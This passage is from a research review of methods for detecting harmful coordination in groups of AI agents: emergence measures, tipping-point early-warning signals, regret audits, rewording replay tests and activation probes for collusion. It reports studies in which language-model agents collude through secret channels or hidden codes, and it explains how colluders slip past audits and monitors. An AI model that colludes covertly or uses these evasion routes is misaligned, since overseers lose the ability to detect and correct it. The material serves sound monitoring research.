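Groups whose members all think alike do badly at this game. For example, suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 83. If they all guess 8, the total is 80, and if they all move to 9, it is 90, so identical agents can alternate between too low and too high forever. They can win if three guess 9 and seven guess 8, but nobody can tell them who should do which. Human groups reliably solve the game by settling into different roles.

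In a preliminary round of 7,150 games with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, each additional member cut a group's odds of success by about 8%. For the main experiment, Riedl chose groups of ten because they found the game hardest. There were 600 groups, 200 for each of three prompts:

- The plain prompt explained the game and advised agents to guess the midpoint of the range that was still possible.
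- The persona prompt added a character for each agent, with a name, a job and a personality. Each group drew ten characters from a stock of twenty.
- The theory-of-mind prompt kept the characters and also told agents to consider what the others might guess and to adapt their own guess to complement the group.

The third prompt did get agents to reason about one another. One agent, playing a joker from Barcelona, chose the midpoint, hoping that clever companions would "flank me with 8 and 10".

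Riedl recorded how far each guess was from an equal share of the target and used the group's total error as the macro variable V. Because most games were short, Riedl sorted these values into two categories, high and low, and predicted one round ahead.

Even random data can produce a positive score in a short game, so Riedl compared each group with null models made by shuffling its own record. One shuffle swapped guesses between agents within a round, which destroyed any lasting roles. The other cut the game into blocks of two rounds and rearranged them, which destroyed the order of events. The second shuffle also breaks up each agent's private habits, so agents that ignored one another could in theory score higher than their shuffled data. To guard against this, Riedl repeated the analysis after removing each agent's steady drift over time, and again after removing the behaviour of a simulated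 agent that mechanically guessed the midpoint and ignored the others.

### What the tests found

Pooled over many groups, the results support emergence. For each prompt, Ψ was higher than in the shuffled data by more than chance would explain, and so was emergence capacity in the main analysis. The agents exchanged no messages, so Riedl found signs of group structure from a record of guesses alone, as supporters of a general alarm would hope.

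Riedl also ran a coalition test, which measures how well three agents' current guesses together predict the group's next error, and whether all three predict it better than the best pair does. The table gives the main results. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect.

| Result | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
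| Ψ above the shuffled data | yes (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶) | yes (p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷) | yes (p = 0.02) |
| Groups that pass the emergence-capacity test individually | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents predict the group's next error | no (p = 0.97) | no (p = 0.85) | yes (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴) |
| The third agent adds to the best pair | slightly (p = 0.026) | no | no |

An operator who ranked the three kinds of group by synergy would have put the best-coordinated kind last. Groups with the theory-of-mind prompt had the most clearly differentiated roles and were the only ones whose members' guesses reliably predicted where the group was heading. Yet they had the weakest evidence of a positive Ψ and the lowest share of groups that passed the emergence-capacity test. Riedl attributes this to the agents converging on a shared way of playing, which made the group stable but its information redundant.

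An alarm also has to judge one group at a time, and the evidence that these measures can do so is much weaker. Only about 3.5% of groups had a Ψ that was significant at the 5% level, although about 5% would reach that level by chance if there were nothing to detect. The pooled result must therefore come from a small shift towards positive values across hundreds of groups. After correction for drift and chance, the median Ψ was 0.07, and more than a quarter of the groups scored below zero. Emergence capacity did better, with about 32% of groups individually significant, but this fell to 20% when Riedl switched to MMI and a different correction for small samples.

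The choice of null model could reverse which prompts showed significant emergence. When Riedl used three categories instead of two and removed only drift over time, emergence capacity was significant for the plain and persona prompts but not for theory of mind (p = 0.99). With the simulated midpoint-guesser as the baseline, it was significant only for theory of mind (p = 0.025). Riedl trusts the second comparison more because it removes what agents would produce by following the feedback independently. If that is right, much of the apparent synergy in the other groups didn't require coordination between agents.

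Some of the structure in Riedl's plain groups may reflect overcorrection more than teamwork. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares groups of 2 to 17 language-model agents with human groups playing the same game. When players learned the size of the error, human groups corrected about 77% of it in the next round, while the models on average corrected 139%. In the large groups, 19% of human players kept the same guess for an entire game, which left the adjusting to others. No model did this in any condition. When a group keeps overshooting, its error alternates regularly between too high and too low, which makes it easy to predict. Riedl also attributes the plain groups' small gain from a third agent to passing correlations and oscillation.

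Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per prompt for each.

| Model | Success with plain / persona / theory-of-mind prompt | Emergence capacity, all groups pooled | Ψ, all groups pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% / 14% / 5.5% | significant | not significant (p = 1.00) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% / 59% / 61% | significant | significant (p = 0.015) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% / 75% / 71% | significant | not significant (p = 0.66) |
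| Qwen3 235B | 51% / 71% / 58% | significant | significant (p = 0.0002) |

The smallest model lost most of its games and still passed the pooled test of emergence capacity, so a positive result does not mean that a group can do its task. The two tests disagreed for that model and for Gemini, although a second analysis of Gemini's groups found a positive Ψ with the persona and theory-of-mind prompts. Qwen3, which reasons at length before it answers, often got stuck. Its agents could not work out how 8 could be too low and 9 too high, and failed to conclude that the others had changed their guesses. Riedl had to add an instruction to repeat the last guess if their reasoning started to loop.

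### Synergy, redundancy and success

A link between synergy and group performance would strengthen the case for an alarm, because a group that can carry out its plans is more dangerous. The link is hard to test in this game because successful groups stop playing. Unsuccessful groups therefore have more time to develop complicated patterns, which can make synergy look like a cause of failure. To address this, Riedl measured synergy and redundancy over only the first ten rounds and used statistical weights to account for the 23% of groups that had finished by then.

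Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but their interaction did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014), which means that each helped more when the other was high. In the example with a target of 83, the group needs redundancy, so that all ten agents know the answer lies around 8, and synergy, so that three of them choose 9 while seven choose 8. Riedl also estimated whether the theory-of-mind prompt improved success by raising synergy. The estimated effect was positive but just short of significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.053), and overall success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts.

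This finding counts against the simplest alarm, a threshold on synergy alone, because synergy by itself did not distinguish effective groups from ineffective ones in Riedl's data. An alarm that required both synergy and redundancy to be high would fit the result better, but nobody has built one from these data, and the evidence for it would be a single interaction between the two measures in a single game.

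### From the guessing game to an alarm

Every group in Riedl's experiment pursued a legitimate goal that the experimenter had set, so nobody can use the results to calculate recall for harmful groups. Riedl also set no alarm threshold. The significance tests compare each group with shuffled versions of itself, but an operator would need to know how the scores of harmful groups compare with those of busy, honest ones. Without both kinds of group, nobody can calculate an AUROC or a false-alarm rate.

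The agents also knew they belonged to a group, and the prompt asked them to help it. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) makes this point about several experiments on coordination, including Riedl's. Safety researchers worry most about populations that start to coordinate without being asked, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board, and Riedl's game contains no example of that change.

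Guesses in a game are already numbers, but most agents produce text, code and tool calls, which an analyst has to turn into variables before running any of the three tests. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) also recommends information-theoretic measures for groups of language models, and it lists the representation of agents' outputs as one of the difficulties. The choice of variables affects what an alarm can find. If an analyst reduced each agent on the German wiki to its number of edits per hour, the scores could show that agents were active at related times but not that they were passing one another answers.

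Riedl tested whether emergence is detectable early in a game. With data from the first 15 rounds, Ψ was significant for the plain and theory-of-mind prompts and marginal for the persona prompt. With data from the first ten, it was significant only for the theory-of-mind prompt (p = 0.028). These results are again pooled across many groups, and the game has no harmful event, so they can't show how much warning Ψ would give before one.

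The nearest thing to evidence that emergence measures can give advance warning comes from single agents. In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) trained small neural networks by trial and error on six tasks, from balancing a pendulum to surviving in a simplified version of Minecraft. A related measure of emergence, taken early in training, predicted a network's eventual reward better than standard measures such as entropy. But the measure's parts were 64 units inside one network, so the method needs access to a model's internals, which an alarm based on behaviour logs was supposed to avoid.

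## The case for warning signs of a tipping point

Early-warning signals require less data than emergence measures, which need a record of what every agent did. Supporters of these signals track one macro variable, such as average price or queue length, and study how it fluctuates from round to round. They expect the fluctuations to change in a recognisable way before the population tips, meaning that the population shifts abruptly into a different state and does not easily return.

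The best-known statement of the case is *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, a 2009 review in *Nature* by the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues. They argued that ecosystems, financial markets and the climate may all give similar warnings before a sudden shift, because they lose stability in mathematically similar ways. If so, an analyst does not need to know what a system's parts are made of, and the same signals should appear in a population of AI agents.

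### Slow recovery and its traces in the data

Suppose the sellers in a market keep their prices low because anyone who charges more loses customers. If one seller tries a higher price, the others do not follow, and the average price returns to normal a round later. If the sellers gradually become more willing to follow a rise, the average still returns to normal after each disturbance, but it takes longer, which scientists call critical slowing down. At the tipping point, the average stops returning to normal, and the next small rise moves the whole market to a higher price.

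The simplest model of this is a first-order autoregressive process. Let xₜ be the gap between the average price in round t and its usual level. Then

xₜ₊₁ = φ·xₜ + εₜ,

where φ is the share of a disturbance that is left after one round, and ε is a fresh random shock with an average of zero and a variance of σ². If φ is 0.5, a disturbance of 10 cents shrinks to 5 cents after one round and to 0.3 cents after five. If φ is 0.9, 5.9 cents are still left after five rounds. As the tipping point approaches, φ rises towards 1.

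The variance of the price follows from the same equation. Each shock is independent of what came before, so the variances add up:

Var(xₜ₊₁) = φ²·Var(xₜ) + σ².

While conditions hold steady, the variance is the same in every round, which gives

Var(x) = σ²/(1 − φ²).

The variance is 1.33σ² when φ is 0.5 and 5.26σ² when φ is 0.9. The shocks are the same size in both cases, but their effects fade more slowly when φ is higher, so they accumulate. An analyst can also estimate φ directly, because in this model it equals the lag-1 autocorrelation, which is the correlation between values in consecutive rounds.

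Variance is ambiguous on its own. If φ stays at 0.5 and the shocks double in size, the variance rises to 5.33 times the original σ², almost the same reading as before, although the market is no closer to tipping. The autocorrelation would distinguish the two cases because it would stay at 0.5. But autocorrelation can mislead too. If the sellers' wholesale costs start to drift slowly, their prices will drift as well, and each round will resemble the last even if the market recovers from shocks as quickly as before.

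### Windows and trend tests

A monitor has a single log and must estimate these quantities as the log grows. The usual method is a rolling window, in which the analyst computes the variance of, for example, the latest 100 rounds, then moves the window forward by one round and repeats. A short window gives erratic readings, and a long one is slow to show a change. An expanding window, which keeps everything since the start, avoids the choice of length. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, used this method on honey-bee colonies. They first subtracted slow trends such as the change of season, because a steady rise or fall would inflate both statistics.

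The analyst then needs to decide whether the readings are rising. The standard measure is Kendall's τ. To calculate it, the analyst counts the pairs of readings in which the later one is higher, subtracts the pairs in which it is lower, and divides by the total number of pairs. For variances of 2, 3, 5, 4 and 6, nine of the ten pairs rise and one falls, so τ is 0.8. An unbroken rise gives a τ of 1, and readings with no trend give about 0. But neighbouring windows share most of their data, so their readings tend to move together and can produce a high τ by chance.

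### Conventions in language-model populations

There is good evidence that populations of language-model agents can tip. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), agents met in random pairs and each picked a name from a short list. The pair received a reward if the names matched and a penalty if they did not. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters and did not know that it belonged to a larger population. Whole populations still settled on a single name without a leader.

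The populations also developed preferences that their members lacked. Agents that showed no bias between two names when tested alone could, as a group, settle on one far more often than the other, so testing each agent separately would not have revealed the group's preference.

In a further experiment, the researchers added agents that always proposed a different name, whatever the others did. Once this committed minority was large enough, the other agents abandoned the established convention. The size needed varied widely between models.

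This is close to the situation the theory describes, with the share of committed agents as the condition that pushes the population towards a switch. However, the researchers wanted to know how large a minority had to be to cause the switch. They did not test whether variance or autocorrelation rose before the other agents switched, so the experiments did not predict a transition. Someone could test this by adding committed agents slowly, with a comparison group in which their number stays fixed.

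### Communities with altered values

In *Human Values Matter* (April 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured autocorrelation in a population of agents. They built a simulated community in which agents running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, worked in three shared factories and needed about one unit of resources a day to survive. The agents could send messages, give each other resources, attack each other or recruit newcomers. The researchers changed the agents' values with a short instruction, for example to reject benevolence and look after their own advantage.

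When every agent had been told to reject benevolence, the population soon collapsed. Rejecting tradition instead produced a brief boom. Mixed communities seemed to change abruptly once the altered agents reached a certain share. But the researchers tried only five shares, from 0% to 100%, with three runs of 15 agents at each, so they could locate any threshold only very roughly.

To find out how close a community was to collapse, Zhang and colleagues started runs with 3 to 33 agents, each with a 50% chance of receiving the altered value. They recorded whether populations of each size tended to grow or shrink, and found two balance points, a stable size to which large communities returned and a lower one below which communities dwindled. The gap between the two is the number of members a community could lose before it would be expected to collapse. The last column of the table converts the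 autocorrelation into the time a disturbance would take to halve under the autoregressive model.

| Value removed | Gap, in agents | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 | 16 days |
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 | 46 days |
| Power | 11.2 | 0.989 | 63 days |
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 | 99 days |

The order is what the theory predicts, with slower recovery in the communities closer to collapse, but the recovery times are hard to take literally. Runs lasted 46 days on average across the whole study, and at most 100, so a typical run in the communities that rejected power or benevolence would end before a disturbance had halved. A population count also changes little from one day to the next, and because the researchers measured deviations from an average size, a community that grew steadily would have a high autocorrelation without any slowing down.

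The researchers also did not predict a transition. Each community had its mix of values from the first day, so none was drifting towards a tipping point. The researchers calculated the autocorrelations afterwards, using only runs that had not collapsed, and compared them between conditions. At best, an operator could use this method to tell which of two populations is more fragile, but not when either would fail.

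Agents told to reject power deceived and betrayed each other less than unaltered agents did, but their communities were closer to collapse. In the logs, they appear to have resisted hierarchy so strongly that they had little incentive to expand. A monitor that checked each agent for deception would have rated them better than the unaltered agents, despite the greater risk to the group.

### Collapses by chance and sudden shocks

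Much of the support for early-warning signals comes from looking back at systems that collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) explained the problem with this in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*. They simulated a population that was not approaching a tipping point but could still collapse by chance, and then examined only the runs that did. Many of these runs showed the supposed warning signs beforehand, because a population that collapses by chance has usually had a string of shocks in the same direction, which looks like slow recovery. An analyst who studied only the logs of the Hugging Face attack could make the same mistake. A fair test also needs populations that did not tip, and even a good warning sign will give mostly false alarms if tipping is rare.

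The theory covers only some kinds of sudden change. Proverbio and colleagues explain that critical slowing down occurs only when disturbances are small and a condition changes slowly while the current state loses its stability. A large random fluctuation can knock a system out of a state that was still stable, in which case recovery would not be expected to slow beforehand. The same is true of an abrupt shock, or of conditions that change faster than the system can respond.

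At least one known AI incident looks like a shock. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face joined only after one of them reported success. If that report caused the surge, there may have been no earlier slowing to detect. The committed minorities would fit the theory better than this incident does if they grew gradually.

### The honey-bee test

In November 2026, Proverbio and colleagues published a test that included survivors. They used temperature records from ten beehives in northern Italy, taken every 20 minutes from August to November 2018. Five of the hives had been treated against *Varroa* mites. Four of the five untreated colonies collapsed, and the other six colonies survived. Bees keep a healthy hive at about 35 °C in summer, so the researchers used temperature as a stand-in for the colony's strength, which is slow and disruptive to measure directly.

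They used AUROC to measure how well a trend in each statistic separated the colonies that collapsed from those that survived. The separation was poor with both daily averages and the full record.

| Statistic | Daily averages | Every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and autocorrelation rose in many of the hives that later failed, as expected in theory, but they also rose in healthy hives. A plain fall in temperature was the best indicator, but it was not much better than guessing. All these figures are uncertain because there were only ten hives.

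The researchers also turned the temperature trend into an alarm that went off when τ stayed above a threshold for five days. They chose the threshold that worked best on these same hives, which probably made the alarm look better than it would on new ones. With daily averages, the alarm caught two of the four collapses (50% recall) and also went off in all six colonies that survived (a 100% false-alarm rate). With the full record, it caught all four collapses (100% recall) but still went off in every surviving colony. Most of the false alarms in the daily data came in October or later, when healthy hives cool down too.

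Some warnings would have been early enough to use. In one hive that later failed, the alarm went off 25 days before the temperature pattern broke down, but a beekeeper could not have told this alarm apart from the others.

A simulation by the same team suggests that the signals were real but that detecting them takes far more data. In the model, the death rate of foraging bees rose gradually until the colony could no longer sustain itself. With a year of data at each death rate, neither variance nor autocorrelation showed a lasting significant trend, however often the researchers sampled. To find one, they needed about 1,600 days of data at each of ten death rates, but infested colonies can collapse within one or two years.

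This obstacle may be smaller for AI agents. The model colony takes about two weeks to recover from most of a disturbance, so 1,600 days is roughly 100 recovery times. A group of trading agents that recovers within a minute would supply the same amount of data in under two hours. However, conditions would have to stay nearly constant for that long at each step towards the tipping point. Measuring more often also doesn't help if the quantity measured is a poor indicator of the group's state. In several hives the temperature held steady while the colony shrank, and an average price or message count could be just as loosely related to what a group of agents is about to do.

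### Replies from simulations

Researchers at the University of Michigan worked on several of these weaknesses in 2026. Their evidence comes from equations and simulations of ecosystems, epidemics and similar systems, not from AI agents.

The first problem is that a rising variance does not have to mean anything. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, starts from the fact that near a genuine tipping point the variance should rise more and more steeply. If u is the condition that slowly changes and u* is its value at the tipping point, the theoretical curve is

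V(u) = a/(u* − u)^γ + b,

where a, b and γ are constants and γ is ½ or 1 for the common types of tipping point. Masuda's test, TIPMOC, fits both this curve and a straight line to the variances measured so far. It raises an alarm when the curve fits clearly better three times in a row, after a penalty for its extra constants.

The test detected between 93% and 100% of the transitions in seven simulated set-ups with 100 runs each. It raised no alarms in 200 runs of two models without a tipping point. In one of these models, the noise gradually increased and the average τ was 0.87, higher than in any of the set-ups that did tip, so an alarm based on τ alone would have done badly.

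These results are encouraging, but the test had plenty of data, with 100 readings at each of up to 50 values of u. The test is also much better at detecting a tipping point than at locating it. Depending on the set-up, between 21% and 91% of the estimates of u* fell within a tolerance of 10% of the range that u covered. Masuda did not try the method on real data because there is still little experimental evidence that variance follows the theoretical curve. An operator of AI agents would also not know what u is. In one of the models, though, the test still detected 93% of the transitions when Masuda withheld the uneven spacing of u.

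A second problem is that an observer may see only a few members of a population. Kato and Masuda (2026), in *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations*, simulated networks of 43 to 217 oscillators. Each oscillator runs through a cycle at its own speed, and the oscillators synchronize when the links between them become strong enough. The practical criterion handles this kind of coordination badly, as with the ten agents that switched together and scored −9.

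Kato and Masuda applied TIPMOC to data from only three to five oscillators in each network. The best signal was how much each oscillator wavered around its own steady rhythm. It gave a warning before the transition in 82% of runs when they picked the oscillators at random and in 100% when they picked the most informative ones. To find those, however, they had to observe the whole network once when it was already close to the transition. The choice of signal mattered more than the choice of oscillators. The variance of the group's overall synchrony worked in every run when they observed all the oscillators, but in at most 5% when they observed only a few. Every simulation ended in synchrony, so they could not measure a false-alarm rate.

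A third approach uses a snapshot of many agents at one moment instead of a long record. The obvious statistic, the spread between the agents, can fall rather than rise as a tipping point approaches, because members of a network differ from one another to begin with. *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* (Bandara, Yu and Masuda, 2026) therefore compares each member with its own past. Suppose four sellers usually charge 8, 10, 12 and 14, and today they charge 10, 10, 12 and 12. The variance of their prices has fallen from 6.7 to 1.3, but the variance of their departures from their usual prices (+2, 0, 0 and −2) has risen from 0 to 2.7.

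Bandara and colleagues tested this on 40 networks in ten scenarios. They looked for a significant steepening of the signal before the first member tipped, and found it in at least 85% of the networks in eight scenarios and in 60% in the worst one. In scenarios where the links between members weakened, ordinary variance met this test in at most 20% of the networks. A random fifth of the members gave nearly as good a warning as all of them, which would help an observer who sees only part of a market. Here too, every simulation contained a transition, so the figures measure recall but not false alarms.

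A snapshot can miss collusion if all members change their behaviour by the same amount. In *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (2026), Masuda proves that the expected variance across a network is the sum of two parts, one from lasting differences between members and one from their fluctuations. A movement that all members share adds nothing to the second part. If the four sellers each raised their usual price by 3, every departure from the usual price would be +3, so the variance of the departures would be zero. The snapshot would not show the increase, but the average price over time would.

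## The case for detectors built for collusion

When four sellers each raise their price by 3, they may have agreed to do so, or their wholesale price may have gone up. Emergence measures and early-warning signals cannot distinguish these cases because neither includes a definition of wrongdoing. Supporters of purpose-built detectors focus on one harm, collusion, and look for evidence that distinguishes it from honest behaviour. They give up on catching unforeseen harms, but they can stage both collusion and honest behaviour that resembles it to measure recall and false alarms.

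Different forms of collusion leave different evidence. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) distinguishes three. Agents may agree on a price in plain words, which anyone reading their messages can notice. They may use a private code that makes their messages look innocent. Or their rewards may be aligned, for example because two sellers both earn a bonus on their combined profit. They then need not write anything incriminating.

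### Mutual information between agents' actions

*Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games* (Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava, 2022) uses the mutual information between players' actions as the sign of collusion. Suppose three people play many rounds of rock, paper, scissors, and two of them have secretly agreed on their moves. If the two always make the same move, and play rock, paper and scissors equally often, their mutual information is 1.58 bits. If they follow the agreement in only half the rounds and otherwise play at random, it drops to 0.33 bits.

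In experiments, the method detected varying levels of collusion in repeated rock, paper, scissors. The researchers also extended it to poker, where players act in turn and see only some of the cards. An analyst needs only a record of actions, and the same calculation works for any game.

Games suit this method because their rules usually forbid players to share information, so honest players should act largely independently. Markets have no such rule, and Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that no reasonable definition of collusion can forbid correlated prices. Hotels in a business district all charge more on weekdays because they know demand is higher then. An analyst could adjust for the day of the week, but would also have to adjust for every other influence the hotels share.

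The measure can also miss a successful cartel. If two colluding sellers both charge 12 every day, neither price has any entropy, so the mutual information between them is 0.

### An audit of forgone profit

A cartel member can profit by slightly undercutting its partners' high prices and taking some of their customers. An independent seller would take that gain, so a seller that keeps passing it up is suspicious. Hartline and colleagues base an audit on this idea. They measure a seller's regret, which is the extra profit it would have made by choosing other prices if everyone else had behaved the same way.

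In the paper's example, two sellers offer competing products to buyers who are equally likely to value each product at any amount from 0 to 1. The costs and prices in the table come from the paper, and the profits per 1,000 buyers follow from its demand formula.

| | Seller 1 | Seller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit cost | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Competitive price | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Profit when both charge competitive prices | 159.5 | 114.2 |
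| Collusive price | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Profit when both charge collusive prices | 171.1 | 120.4 |
| Most profit from cutting its own price alone | 177.3 (at 0.52) | 129.6 (at 0.56) |
| Regret at collusive prices | 6.2 | 9.2 |

Both sellers gain from colluding, but each would gain still more by breaking the agreement. At the competitive prices, neither could gain noticeably by changing only its own price, so their regret is close to zero.

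Over T rounds, the audit calculates

R(c) = max over σ of (1/T) · Σₜ [ u(σ(pₜ)) − u(pₜ) ], with u(p) = (p − c) · xₜ(p).

Here pₜ is the price the seller charged in round t, c is its unit cost, and xₜ(p) is the quantity it would have sold at price p. The rule σ swaps each price for another, for example "charge 0.60 whenever you charged 0.66". This version, which economists call calibrated regret, evaluates each price separately.

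A cruder version compares the seller's earnings with what the best single price would have earned across all rounds, but colluders can pass it. Suppose seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at no more than 0.5. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its partner. No single price would earn it more, so it passes the cruder test. It fails the calibrated regret test because it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66.

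The audit does not flag the hotels, because a higher weekday price is each hotel's best response to weekday demand. It also examines one seller at a time, so an auditor needs no data from the others, and a seller can pass regardless of what its competitors do.

Costs are a harder problem because auditors may not know them. Hartline and colleagues therefore have the regulator set a range of plausible costs and use the one that makes the seller look best. In the example, the collusive prices would be perfectly competitive if the unit costs were about 0.26 and 0.38 instead of 0.10 and 0.20. If the regulator's range includes those figures, both colluders pass. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, confirm that an algorithm can pass by behaving as if its costs were higher. Hartline and colleagues accepted this loophole in the 2024 paper, arguing that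 regulators cannot see into human sellers' minds either.

The other difficulty is that nobody observes what a seller would have sold at a price it did not charge. The 2024 audit deals with this by requiring the seller to choose its prices partly at random and to log three things in each round: the probability of every possible price, the price it drew, and the resulting sales. Sales at rarely used prices then count for more. A sale at a price that had a 1% chance counts a hundredfold. The number of rounds that is certain to be enough is

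T = 2 · ln(2k²/α) · (k · p_max/ε)² · (1/π + 1)²,

where k is the number of possible prices, p_max the highest of them, π the smallest probability of any price, α the tolerated chance of error and ε the margin of error in the estimated regret. With ten prices up to 1, a minimum probability of 1%, a 5% chance of error and a margin of 0.01, that comes to about 170 billion rounds. Fewer may suffice in practice, because the formula has to cover the worst case. But a margin of 0.01 is already too coarse for the two sellers in the table, whose regret per buyer is 0.006 and 0.009. The requirement also has a price for honest sellers, who would have to set a random price in a tenth of all rounds. The 2025 version relaxes it, so that a seller no longer has to give every price a chance.

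Failing the audit does not prove collusion, since an algorithm that is bad at setting prices would also fail. Hartline and colleagues put the burden on the seller because pricing algorithms that pass it already exist. They support the audit with proofs but did not try it on a sample of colluding and honest sellers, so its recall and false-alarm rate have not been measured.

### Regret inside a team

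Many agent populations share a task instead of competing. Regret works in the opposite direction in these teams, because colluders gain at their teammates' expense. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built an audit for such teams. Their agents scheduled hospital patients, divided software tickets or arranged meetings, and the researchers knew the reward for every possible combination of choices.

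An agent's regret is the most it could have earned by changing only its own choice, minus what it did earn. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the suspected colluders. If two suspects average a regret of 2 and the rest of the team averages 5, the advantage is 3.

Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a secret channel without telling them to collude, and compared the results with those of teams that had only a public channel. They repeated this with 19 models. They also had a language model score the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5.

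| Instructions to the pair | Models whose coalition advantage rose | Models whose conversation score rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with the team | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Maximise the pair's joint reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The researchers conclude that most models tend to collude when given the opportunity. The first row only weakly supports this, because any rise above zero counted, and chance alone would put about half the models above zero if the secret channel made no difference. They also acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having another channel.

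Their more useful finding for detection is that agents' messages often didn't match their actions. Some agents planned in their messages to collude but then made ordinary choices, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". In the hospital task, some pairs were told to favour themselves without lowering the team's total reward. When such a pair included the agent that distributes supplies, the pair usually gained an advantage while the team performed as well as an honest one, so an operator tracking only the team's results would have seen nothing wrong.

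The audit also assumes that the auditor already knows which agents to suspect. A team of 20 agents contains 190 pairs, and some would show an advantage by chance.

### Replaying a decision with a reworded message

When two agents share a well-made secret code, a monitor that reads only their messages can do no better than guess. Denamganaï therefore examines how the recipient reacts. A rewording that keeps the meaning of a message should destroy a code carried by its wording, and only an agent that knows the code should care. The test works on logged prompts:

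1. Take a prompt in which the suspected partner received a message from the speaker.
2. Have a language model reword the message without changing its meaning.
3. Give the partner each version several times, and record how often it raises, holds, lowers or withdraws its price.
4. Do the same with an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model that sees the public history but not the partner's private instructions or notes.

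The change in behaviour is measured by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in each action's share of replies. Suppose the partner holds its price in 80% of replies to the original message and lowers it in 20%, and the rewording reverses these shares. The distance is ½ · (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. If the outsider responds to both versions alike, its distance is 0, and the gap between partner and outsider is 0.6. Denamganaï also subtracts the distance that random variation would produce between two sets of replies to the same message.

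The trial used simulated markets with three sellers and three buyers, all running on a DeepSeek model. In the markets with collusion, two sellers were told in their instructions that their companies had a private agreement and that their bonus depended on their combined profit. Some pairs also had a code that one seller used to tell the other whether to hold or lower its price. A script wrote the messages of the seller sending the code. For comparison, a separate language model read all the sellers' messages and judged whether any sellers were colluding.

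| Market | Gap between partner and outsider (95% interval) | Markets flagged by the message reader |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 9 of 10 |
| Joint bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 10 of 10 |
| Joint bonus, plan stated openly | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 10 of 10 |
| Joint bonus and private code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 6 of 10 |
| Code, with an open statement that agrees with it | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 9 of 10, for both kinds of statement together |
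| Code, with an open statement that contradicts it | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | |

The gap was large when there was a code and close to zero otherwise. The message reader flagged nearly all the markets, though it flagged the fewest when the pair used only the code. When it saw only the speaker's messages, it flagged none of the 50 markets.

Some of the nine alarms in the markets without collusion may not have been false. No seller there had instructions to collude, but the sellers talked openly about minimum prices, and a competition authority might well object to that. Even so, the reader never named the pair with the code.

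The replay test works without access to the models' internals or knowledge of the code. Its success so far came under favourable conditions, since Denamganaï supplied the code, chose one that rewording destroys, and used agents that did not expect the test. A pair of agents could instead signal through their choice of topic, which a faithful rewording preserves. The test would also understate a convention that every copy of the model has learned, because the outsider would know it too. It found nothing in the markets where the sellers had only their joint bonus.

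### Activation probes

In principle, activation probes can detect collusion that neither messages nor actions reveal. Rose and colleagues released a benchmark for this, NARCBench, in April 2026. In its main part, a committee of four agents must choose between two options, and two of the agents have secret instructions to push for the worse one. The probe learns a direction in the model's activations that separates colluders from honest agents, and each agent's score is its position along that direction.

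The researchers tried several rules for combining the scores. One takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, so scores of 2.2, 2.0, 0.2 and 0.1 give 2.1 − 0.15 = 1.95. No rule was best in every case. The highest score works well when one agent stands out, while the second rule assumes the monitor knows how many agents are colluding.

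The probes reached an AUROC of 1.00 on committees with all four models tested. The best method for each model also scored 0.99 to 1.00 on a blackjack game that was not part of the probes' training. In that game, one agent counted cards and tipped off a teammate through table talk, and the agents invented a new code for every game. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* reports that Claude Sonnet 5, when given the table talk and told to look for suspicious behaviour, flagged every game, including the honest ones.

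Collusion was harder to detect in other unfamiliar tasks. On a set that included sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation, the best method caught only 38% of it at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Training a probe normally requires examples of known colluders. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need them when the agents share a model and a role. On the committee task, it keeps 85% of the trained probes' advantage over guessing, so where a trained probe has an AUROC of 1.00, the method would score about 0.93. It can divide a committee of four into two pairs but cannot identify which pair is colluding.

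### Whether probes detect collusion or the instruction to collude

In NARCBench, every colluder has received a secret instruction and no honest agent has. A probe could therefore score perfectly by recognising the instruction, whether or not the agent acts on it. Mohsin and Rahman tested this in November 2026 by adding refusers, agents that received the same instruction and a note saying they had decided not to follow it.

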